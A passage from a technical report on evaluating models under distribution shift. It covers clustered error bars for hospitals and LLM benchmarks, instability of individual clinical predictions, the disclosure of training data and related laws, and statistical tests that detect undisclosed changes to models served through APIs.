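If the test cases come from several places, differences between them give some information about shift. Suppose the 500 cases come from five hospitals, 100 from each, and the model's accuracy by hospital is 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 72%. The mean is again 84%. Redrawing individual cases ignores which hospital each case came from, so the margin stays at about 3 points.

The alternative is to treat each hospital as a single observation. The standard deviation between hospitals is 7.1 points, so the standard error of the mean is 7.1/√5, or 3.2 points. With only five observations, the right multiplier is 2.78 (from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96. The margin grows to about 9 points, and the interval runs from 75% to 93%.

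Resampling five hospitals with replacement from the original five gives a narrower interval, about 78% to 88%. Values resampled from only five hospitals vary less than values across hospitals in general, and the plain bootstrap does not correct for this.

Even the wider interval excludes 72%, because it describes the average over hospitals like these. A clinic about to become the sixth site needs a range for one new hospital, which is 2.78 × 7.1 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 21 points, either side of the mean. That range runs from 63% to 100%, so it includes 72% but is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to buy the model. It also assumes that the sixth hospital is like a random draw from the same population as the other five. If none of the five has the new scanner, resampling them can't show how the scanner affects accuracy.

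### Distributional uncertainty

In *Calibrated inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) base a general correction on this kind of disagreement. They split the error of an estimate into sampling uncertainty and distributional uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty comes from having a limited number of cases. Distributional uncertainty comes from drawing cases from a population that differs somewhat from the one of interest, perhaps because of how a site recruited patients or took measurements. Collecting more cases from the same source doesn't remove that difference.

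They model the difference as random, the sum of many small changes that make some events more likely and others less likely without favouring any direction. The variance of an average over n cases is then

δ² × Var(D) / n,

where D is the quantity in the average. An ordinary interval assumes that δ is 1.

To estimate δ, the analyst calculates the same quantity in several ways that should agree, such as in separate subgroups, and checks whether the results differ by more than sampling error would produce. In the hospital example, the variance between hospitals is 50 (in squared points), while sampling 100 cases from each would produce a variance of about 13 by chance. The ratio of the two, δ², is about 3.7, so the 500 cases carry about as much information as 134 independent ones. With equal weights, Jeong and Rothenhäusler's interval has the same margin as the calculation above, about 9 points.

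This method assumes that the distribution changes at random, unlike sensitivity analysis, which searches for the worst case. This assumption gives narrower intervals and lets the data determine the size of the shift. But it is a strong assumption, as Jeong and Rothenhäusler acknowledge, and if a change affects some parts of the distribution more than others, the interval can be too narrow or too wide. The move from 20% to 60% B is one large change in one direction, so the method suits ordinary differences between hospitals better than the arrival of a new scanner.

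*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) provides some evidence for the random model. It uses 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments, and predicts each site's result from another site's. Intervals that assumed no shift contained the new result too rarely, and so did intervals that adjusted for participants' age, gender, education and similar characteristics. But the remaining shift, in the relation between those characteristics and the outcome, was often no larger than the visible shift in the characteristics when both were put on a common scale. Jin and colleagues could therefore use the visible shift to set the width of the intervals, which were reliable and much shorter than worst-case ones.

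These sites were trying to copy one another, which makes small random differences more likely. Jin and colleagues warn that the model may not hold if, for example, one study recruits students and the next recruits middle-aged people. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) allows for both a systematic shift and a random one, and reports robust results across pairs of sites in three datasets.

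### Error bars for tests of language models

A language model's test score is also an average over a sample, in this case a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. The more important correction is for related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. The corrected standard error is

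√( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. For one Anthropic model on DROP, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in ten languages each, it went from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

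Miller also advises comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions. Suppose two models each score about 84% on 500 questions. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a margin of error of 4.5 points for their difference. If the correlation between their results on individual questions is 0.5, a paired comparison of the same answers reduces the margin to 3.2 points.

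The correction for groups becomes unreliable when there are few groups, as with the five hospitals. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, the school problems rewritten with new names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score across draws of problems was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of 10 templates. An ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, resampling whole projects gave an interval that contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one.

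Qiu's remedy is to take the missing information from earlier results. If ρ is the correlation between results on two problems from the same group, and each group has m problems, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Results on other questions gave a ρ of 0.74, so the factor for ten problems per template is about 2.8. Widening the intervals this way brought their coverage to between 93% and 98%. A hospital group could similarly use an older model's results at many sites to estimate how much accuracy varies between sites.

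Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow on small tests, even without groups. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, every redrawn sample is also perfect, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as does the one from the usual formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both have a lower limit of about 84%. For 420 out of 500, the Wilson interval is 80.5% to 87.0%, almost the same as the usual formula's. The choice of formula therefore matters for a test of a few dozen questions,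 but with several hundred, whether the questions are related matters more.

### Near-ties and the choice of questions

Rankings depend on which questions a benchmark contains as well as on how many. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favour some families of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of similar general ability. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families and reweighted them to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using models from one set of owners and scored models from another. They then counted how many pairs of models from different families changed order, among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other. The comparison is with random sets of questions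 of the same size and mix:

| Benchmark | Order reversed, selected questions | Order reversed, random questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random column reflects the kind of variation that a bootstrap over questions measures. On four of the benchmarks, deliberately changing the test's content reversed many more near-ties than this random variation did. An interval based on redrawing questions would therefore understate how easily a different but equally reasonable benchmark could change the order. Overall rankings were stable, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. No family gained consistently, and Zheng and Yang don't claim that the selected questions measure ability better than the full set. A lead of less than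 one point is weak evidence of which model is better, but these results are no reason to distrust a large lead.

### How far one person's prediction moves

A model's overall score can be precise even when its predictions for individuals are unstable. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) distinguishes four levels of stability: the average predicted risk, the distribution of risks, and the predictions for subgroups and for individuals. Riley and Collins simulated a population in which half the people have the outcome, then developed 1,000 models, each from a new sample of 100 people. The average predicted risk was fairly stable, falling between 42% and 58% for 95% of the models. But for one person whose true risk was about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 people per sample, the predictions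 for such a person still varied by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

Developers normally have only one dataset, so Riley and Collins recommend using the bootstrap to imitate other samples. The developers resample the training set, repeat every step of building the model, including the choice of variables, and apply each new model to the people in the original dataset. An instability plot shows each person's original prediction on the horizontal axis and the predictions from all the bootstrap models on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal.

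The spread of bootstrap estimates matters if it could change the decision. *Predicting 7-year-olds mental health in the perinatal period* gives the example of a child with a predicted risk of 20% and a bootstrap range of 10% to 30%. The whole range is above the 8% threshold for high risk, so the child's classification doesn't change.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measure instability in a person's predicted risk separately from instability in the resulting decision. The prediction interval width is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of one person's predicted risks across refitted models. The decision flip rate is the share of pairs of refitted models that lead to different decisions for that person. If 80 of 100 models put a patient above the treatment threshold and 20 put the patient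 below it, 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs lead to different decisions, so the flip rate is about 32%.

Miller and Blume refitted each kind of model 100 times on simulated data, either with a new training sample or with the same sample and a new random seed. They drew fresh samples from the simulated population, which is what a bootstrap tries to imitate. These are the average interval widths, in percentage points, for people with a true risk between 40% and 50%:

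| Model | New data, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed, 500 cases | New seed, 5,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 26.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products | 40.7 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, trained in random steps | 24.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.3 |

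These models would look almost the same in an ordinary evaluation. With new data, their average accuracy was between 72.4% and 73.8% at 500 cases and about 74% at 5,000. But the two-layer network's predictions varied almost twice as much as those of plain logistic regression.

Miller and Blume say the seed has an effect comparable to that of resampling the data. At 500 cases, this overstates the seed's effect on the two-layer network, since the seed produced a width of 13.7 points and new data 49.1. The two were closer at 5,000 cases because more data greatly reduced the variation from sampling but left much of the variation from the seed. Logistic regression trained in random steps was also affected, varying almost as much with the seed as with new data at 5,000 cases, though the standard way of fitting it has no random element. Sensitivity to the seed is a form of underspecification, and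 here it affects individual predictions even without a shift.

Decisions flipped mostly for people near the threshold, which was about 53%. With 500 new cases per refit, the flip rate for people with a true risk of 40% to 50% was 30% for plain logistic regression and 40% for the two-layer network. For people with a true risk below 30%, it was under 3% for every model. In real records of heart attack patients, Miller and Blume found that the networks' predictions instead varied most for patients at high risk, but the threshold was only about 7%, so much of that variation didn't change the decision. They recommend choosing the more stable model when two are about equally accurate, which seems sensible for any model that guides individual treatment.

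### Training a model to be more stable

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, build the bootstrap into training. They first fit 200 networks to redrawn versions of the training data, then train a final network to minimise

(ordinary training loss) + λ × (average difference between its predictions and theirs),

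where the differences are between logarithms of predicted risks and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They measured how far each network's predictions lay, on average, from the median prediction of the bootstrap networks. In the heart attack data, the distance fell from 5.9 points for an ordinary network to 1.9. In data from the Framingham Heart Study, it fell from 8.8 to 5.7. The AUROC stayed about the same.

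The method requires training 200 extra networks, which takes about as much computation as an ensemble that averages the 200 predictions. The ensemble was even more stable, but Matijevic and Yau prefer a single network because an ensemble's members can rely on different features, which makes the ensemble harder to explain.

The real-data gains may also be overstated. An ordinary network should look like a typical bootstrap network, with about 5% of its predictions in the outer 5% of the bootstrap range. The share was 6% in the simulated data but 87% in the heart attack data, so the ordinary network there probably differed for some reason other than the choice of sample. The improvement in the simulation was smaller, from 4.8 to 3.4 points. The penalty also pulls predictions towards the bootstrap networks, so measuring closeness to their median favours the method. A stricter test would repeat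 the whole procedure on new samples and compare the final networks.

### What refitting cannot establish

Refitting a small clinical model 200 times is practical. Doing the same with a leading language model would cost about 200 times as much as the original training, which is too expensive for a stability check. Developers can still resample the test questions or ask the model the same question several times. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records can resample those records and repeat the fine-tuning, but this does not measure any instability from the original training.

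Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call a training procedure stable if removing one random training case changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with probability at most δ. They study black-box tests, which rely only on running the procedure on various datasets and observing the predictions. Such a test is valid if it has only a small chance, say 5%, of certifying an unstable procedure as stable, whatever the procedure and the data distribution.

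One valid test splits the data into separate training sets, fits the model to each with and without one case, and counts the large changes. Suppose δ is 5%. Even if no large change occurs, the test needs 59 training sets, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 5%. If the procedure trains on 500 cases, the test needs 29,500 labelled cases. A developer with that many cases would want to train on all of them, and certifying the procedure that does so would require 59 times as many.

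The bootstrap can produce any number of training sets from the same 500 cases, but this doesn't remove the limits on testing stability without assumptions. Such a test has to work even for strange training procedures. For example, a procedure could be stable whenever the data contain a duplicate, as a bootstrap sample of 500 almost certainly does, and erratic otherwise. Kim and Barber proved limits that apply to every black-box test, however it chooses its datasets. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the result to other kinds of data, such as categories, and concludes that with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that is always valid. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) establishes similar limits on testing how well a training procedure performs, rather than a single trained model, and finds that assuming stability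 doesn't remove them.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every procedure, and few real procedures behave as oddly as the one with the duplicates. Mathematicians have proved that some simple methods, such as nearest neighbours and ridge regression, are stable, so those don't need this test. For other models, large differences between refits are good evidence of instability, but small differences are evidence of stability only if the procedure behaves similarly on new and redrawn samples. A vendor can truthfully report that 95% of predictions moved by less than 5 points in 200 refits, but this does not certify that the model is stable.

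## Monitoring models whose training data are undocumented

A vendor that refits its model 200 times has the training data to do it with. A hospital that uses a leading language model usually has neither the data nor a usable description of them, and this affects most of the tools in the earlier sections:

| Tool | What it needs from the training set | What is left without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
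| Input tests | A sample of training inputs | Comparison with inputs the user has collected |
| OOD detection | A boundary between familiar and unfamiliar | Comparison with a chosen reference, or the model's own confidence |
| Accuracy estimates without labels | Labelled examples from P | The same methods, starting from the user's labelled cases |
| Decomposition of a drop | Labelled examples from before the shift | Comparison of two periods of the user's own data |
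| Sensitivity analysis | Nothing, if the user has a labelled sample | All of it |
| Influence functions | Every example to be scored, and the model's gradients | Scores for fine-tuning data that the user added to an open model |
| The bootstrap | The whole set, for refitting | Resampling of the test cases |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection also has no fixed meaning when the training data are undocumented. A clinic that knows what is in the training set can look up whether an image from scanner C is OOD. Without that information, clinics have to choose their own reference sets, and two clinics with different sets can classify the same image differently without either being wrong.

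Two of the monitors described earlier partly avoid the need for training data. D3M needs none while it monitors, but developers have to build it in when they train the model. Prediction-powered monitoring uses only current cases, some of them with true labels, so it works for any model.

### Drawings in the training data

Undocumented training data also make a good result on a shifted test set hard to interpret. CLIP, the image-text model mentioned earlier, became known for classifying drawings, paintings and sketches far better than models trained on ImageNet's photographs. Many researchers took this as evidence that it could generalise to unfamiliar kinds of image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) tested whether these kinds of image were unfamiliar to CLIP.

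The researchers started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of the labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. They set strict thresholds, so that about 98% of the images sorted into a category belonged there, and discarded uncertain cases. This left 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, since some collections of "drawings" contained photographs.

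They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. These are the average accuracies on the cleaned test sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
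| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy was less than half as high on renditions and slightly higher on natural images. The third row is the clearest evidence because the researchers only replaced natural images with renditions, and accuracy on renditions more than doubled. The random sample differs from the first set in other ways too, including a large share of ambiguous images.

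The models still generalised to some extent, since 17.8% is far better than guessing when most of the test sets have hundreds of classes. The 17.8% may be a little too high, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time would leave about a million unsuitable images among the 57 million. The models were small, but the ratio between the first two rows stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger training sets.

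Domain contamination occurs when the training data contain other images of the same kind as the test images, such as drawings. In sample contamination, they contain copies of the test images themselves. One study removed close matches to the test images from a training collection and found that CLIP still did well on drawings, which seemed to confirm that it could generalise. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Checking for copied test items is therefore not enough to establish that a test measures performance under shift.

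The same mistake is possible in the A/B example. If the vendor doesn't reveal that 20% of the training images came from scanner B, the clinic could assume that B was unfamiliar to the model and expect about the same 60% accuracy on scanner C. But the model learned from B images, so its accuracy on C could be much lower. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could test the claim about CLIP only because LAION is public, and outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment for a model with secret training data.

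### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose each of 100 facts. Twenty of these concern training data, including its size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether any third party has direct access to it. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

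The lower scores in 2025 are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and that the list of companies also changed. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that training data were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, and without that information users can't rule out even sample contamination. Publishing a model's weights doesn't mean publishing its data, and three of the most influential developers of open models (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged only 30 out of 100 on the index.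 A hospital may get more information from companies that sell mainly to businesses, which received about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models, such as data and compute.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a six-page template on 24 July 2025, in which providers give general information, list their data sources (public datasets, private datasets, web crawls, user data, synthetic data and others) and describe some of how they processed the data. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the requirement took effect.

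In the first months, few providers complied. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, along with a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labelled as one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They then scored the five documents on 242 points:

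| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The Phi-4 document answers the question of whether the training data included public data by stating that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information. The other four documents were mostly good. But the scores measure how clearly and completely a provider filled in the form, and how well the result helps people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Bria's summary scored 95% for usefulness partly because its model used only licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data.

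California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to a court quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued to block the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that it also claims its datasets are trade secrets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the opposing view, that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems and that transparency laws can change this.

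The most recent ruling is from 4 March 2026, when District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. As Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports, the judge found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

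### Whether a summary is enough for a shift test

A summary of the training data is usually not enough to test for distribution shift. A KS test, MMD or a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones needs a sample of the training inputs, which a summary doesn't contain. The population stability index (PSI) needs only the share of the training data in each category, but a list of sources doesn't provide that either. Suppose a summary lists scanners A and B as sources, and 60% of a clinic's images now come from B. PSI is 0 if B supplied 60% of the training images, 0.72 if it supplied 20%, and about 4 if it supplied 0.2%, but the summary would list the same two scanners in each case.

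A list of sources is still useful for simpler questions. If a complete list doesn't include scanner B, the clinic knows that the model wasn't trained on scans from B. If a summary includes a large web crawl, a hospital shouldn't treat a model's success on a well-known public test as evidence of performance under shift, because the crawl may have included the test. If every source is a downloadable public dataset, outsiders can draw their own sample and run any of the tests. A summary makes a proper shift test possible only in this last case, which is much more likely for small open models than for leading ones.

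If the training data are secret, it would be better for an independent auditor or the developer to run the test. A hospital could send a sample of its cases, with patients' details removed, and receive a test statistic and the cases least like the training data, which would stay private. Someone would still have to choose which training data to compare the sample with, because a leading model learns from web text, licensed material, human-written answers and synthetic data in several stages. A hospital's prompts could be common in one stage and absent from another.

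### A reference set of the user's own cases

The most practical substitute is a reference set of randomly sampled recent cases from the clinic, for which doctors have established the correct answers. The clinic can then use any of the input tests to compare later batches with this set. Providers usually don't give customers the model's internal features, but the clinic can calculate features with a separate open model.

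This tests whether current inputs resemble the cases on which somebody checked the model, rather than whether they resemble the training data. That is often more useful for a user to know. Resemblance to the training data does not guarantee accuracy: in the A/B example, B images made up a fifth of the training data, and the model is still wrong on 40% of them. The clinic's own cases are also less likely than those in a public test to have been in the training data.

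The Royal Statistical Society's recommendation, however, concerns similarity to the training data, which a private reference set can't show. The set also covers rare cases poorly. If a kind of case makes up 1% of the total, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 200 contains none. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, and if the model is right on six of them, the margin of error for its estimated accuracy is around 30 percentage points. When a rare case has no equivalent in the reference set, the clinic can't tell whether the training data included thousands of similar cases or none.

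The choice of features also matters, because two kinds of prompt may have similar features in the open model but very different ones in the model under study. In the same way, the features of cats and dogs overlapped in the network that had never learned to tell them apart.

### Inferring the training data from the model

Training leaves traces in a model's weights, and researchers have begun to work backwards from these. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, try to find data that could have turned a known base model into its fine-tuned version. Both sets of weights must be available, as they are for many open models. The method, SELECT, works as follows:

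1. Take a large public collection of texts and use the fine-tuned model to label them.
2. For each text, calculate the direction in which training on it would move the parameters.
3. Choose texts one at a time so that their combined effect points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

This resembles the gradient similarity used for influence scores, with the difference between the two models in place of a query. Choosing the texts together is important because taking those with the highest individual scores produced near-copies of one another, and the result was worse than a random choice.

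To test the method, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples of a task, then chose 1,000 substitutes from 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on those. These are the new models' accuracies:

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | The real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
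| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT found useful training data, but they were not very similar to the original data. On a measure of distance between the meanings of two sets of texts, the chosen passages were 1.07 from the real news articles, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In a separate check, the distance was still 0.69 when real examples had replaced all the chosen ones. The substitutes are therefore a poor reference for a shift test. If the clinic compared new inputs with Wikipedia passages that are useful for teaching a model about news, it would detect a shift even if the inputs were the kind of news the model had learned from.

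The method is more promising when the public collection contains the real data. As Morris and colleagues raised the share of real examples among the candidates from about 10% to 90%, the chosen data became more accurate and more like the original. But the method can recover only fine-tuning data, not the data used to train the base model, which are usually the larger unknown.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, address that larger set, though they estimate only how often particular names appeared in it. They study facts such as which city is a country's capital. A language model turns the country's name into a list of numbers s at a middle layer, and after many more steps produces another list o, from which it outputs the city. For some relations, one simple formula approximates all those steps for almost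 every country:

o ≈ Ws + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for the whole relation. The researchers estimated them from eight examples. They then measured how often they could use the formula to edit s so that the model gave a different, chosen answer, such as Madrid instead of Paris. A score near 1 means that the formula captures how the model recalls the fact.

This score depends strongly on how often the two names occur together in the training data. The researchers counted occurrences of about 10,000 names in the 2 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. Across 25 relations, the correlation between the score and the number of joint appearances was 0.82. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the score was consistently high for relations whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average, however early in training they reached that count. The threshold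 was about 2,000 for the GPT-J model and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo model.

Because the relationship is so regular, it can be used in reverse. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression that uses measurements inside a model to predict how often a term appeared in its training data, and they report low error even on a different model with different training data. In principle, a hospital could use this on an open model to estimate whether the name of a drug or disease was common or rare in its training text, which would help it decide which subjects to test first.

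The estimates are approximate, however, and counts of names give much less information than a sample of texts would. For example, a drug could appear thousands of times in advertisements and never in a clinical note. Both this method and SELECT need the model's weights, so neither works on a model that a company offers only through its own servers.

### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers can also study models whose training data are public and assume that models with undisclosed data behave similarly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for CLIP, and the earlier finding that newer medical reviews are rarer in training text came from OLMo 2's public corpus. When the training data are public, researchers can run one shift test against them and another against a private reference set, then check how often the second test gives the right warning.

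General patterns are more likely than specific numbers to carry over from one model to another. It seems reasonable to expect that a leading model does better on drawings because its training data included drawings. But the number of joint appearances needed for a simple internal formula was four times as high in the smaller OLMo model as in the larger one. Earlier sections also described models with the same test score that responded very differently to a shift. A hospital can use an open model to choose its monitoring methods, but it still has to measure the accuracy of the model it uses.

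### When the model itself changes

In the cases discussed so far, the model stayed the same while the data changed. But most users of leading language models reach them through an API, an interface that sends prompts to a provider's computers, and the provider can change what runs there at any time. It might update the model, store the weights at lower precision to save money, edit the standing instructions that accompany every prompt, or switch hardware.

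Some changes are accidents. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. In three incidents that year, altered instructions reached users of the version of Grok on the social network X. A regulator who approves a service after a single assessment is also assuming that the model behind it won't change.

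Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect such changes. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens as well as the text. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the provider's computers process each request together with other people's. The method therefore repeats the request, averages the log probability of each token, and compares two periods:

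S = (1/m) Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the first and second periods, and m is the number of tokens. If the averages for two tokens move from −0.5 and −1.2 to −0.6 and −1.0, S is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. Random splits of the pooled requests give a p-value, as with MMD.

One letter is enough because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, and therefore its response to almost any prompt. The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models and compared their method with two text-based tests. One of these asks 100 algebra questions and compares the accuracy on each. The other collects 50-token responses to 25 prompts and compares them with MMD, using a kernel based on how many tokens differ. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices:

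| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Text responses compared with MMD | 0.67 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage overall is the price. But the log probabilities could detect much smaller changes, such as the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions reliably detected only the removal of about 6%.

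The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They set a high threshold for an alarm: at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and above 1.0 in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints.

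No provider confirmed a change, so the count is based only on the statistics. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may be harmless. In one, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text.

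The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. A provider could also evade the test by recognising the prompt "x" and returning stored values, though getting caught would do more damage to its reputation.

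### Detecting changes from the text alone

A newer method needs only the output text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. If the logit of the first exceeds that of the second by g, the model chooses the first over the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

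where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. With an exact tie, the model picks each token half the time. Suppose a small update raises g from 0 to 0.01. At the usual temperature of 1, the probability moves only from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it moves to 99.995%, so a few requests are enough. For prompts without a tie, a low temperature has the opposite effect, because the model gives the same answer before and after the update.

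Exact ties should be very rare, but limited numerical precision and variation between requests make them common enough in practice. To find them, the researchers sent random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that got more than one answer. They sampled each of these 50 times as a reference. A later check takes three new samples from each of five prompts and compares the answers with the reference.

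On altered open models, this method had an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competitor that also used only text reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog explained one of them: the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a completely different one. The sample is small, but unlike the earlier 37 cases, it includes a change known to be real.

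The method found border inputs on about three-quarters of 131 cheap endpoints, but that figure may not apply to the leading models. It also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the model's first token. This could be a serious obstacle, since providers of leading models often hide at least part of the reasoning.

### Replaying a fixed set of prompts

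Both trackers detect changes but don't show whether accuracy has fallen. To check accuracy, a hospital can keep a fixed set of prompts with checked answers and resend it at intervals. Because the prompts are identical each time, any lasting difference in the responses must come from the provider's side.

Suppose the clinic uses its A/B model through an API, and keeps 1,000 images in the original 80/20 mix. The model was right on 84% of them at first. Accuracy on current cases has now fallen, and the clinic replays the fixed set:

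| Fixed set | Current cases | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84% | 72% | The model is the same, but the cases or their correct answers have changed |
| 76% | 76% | The model has got worse |
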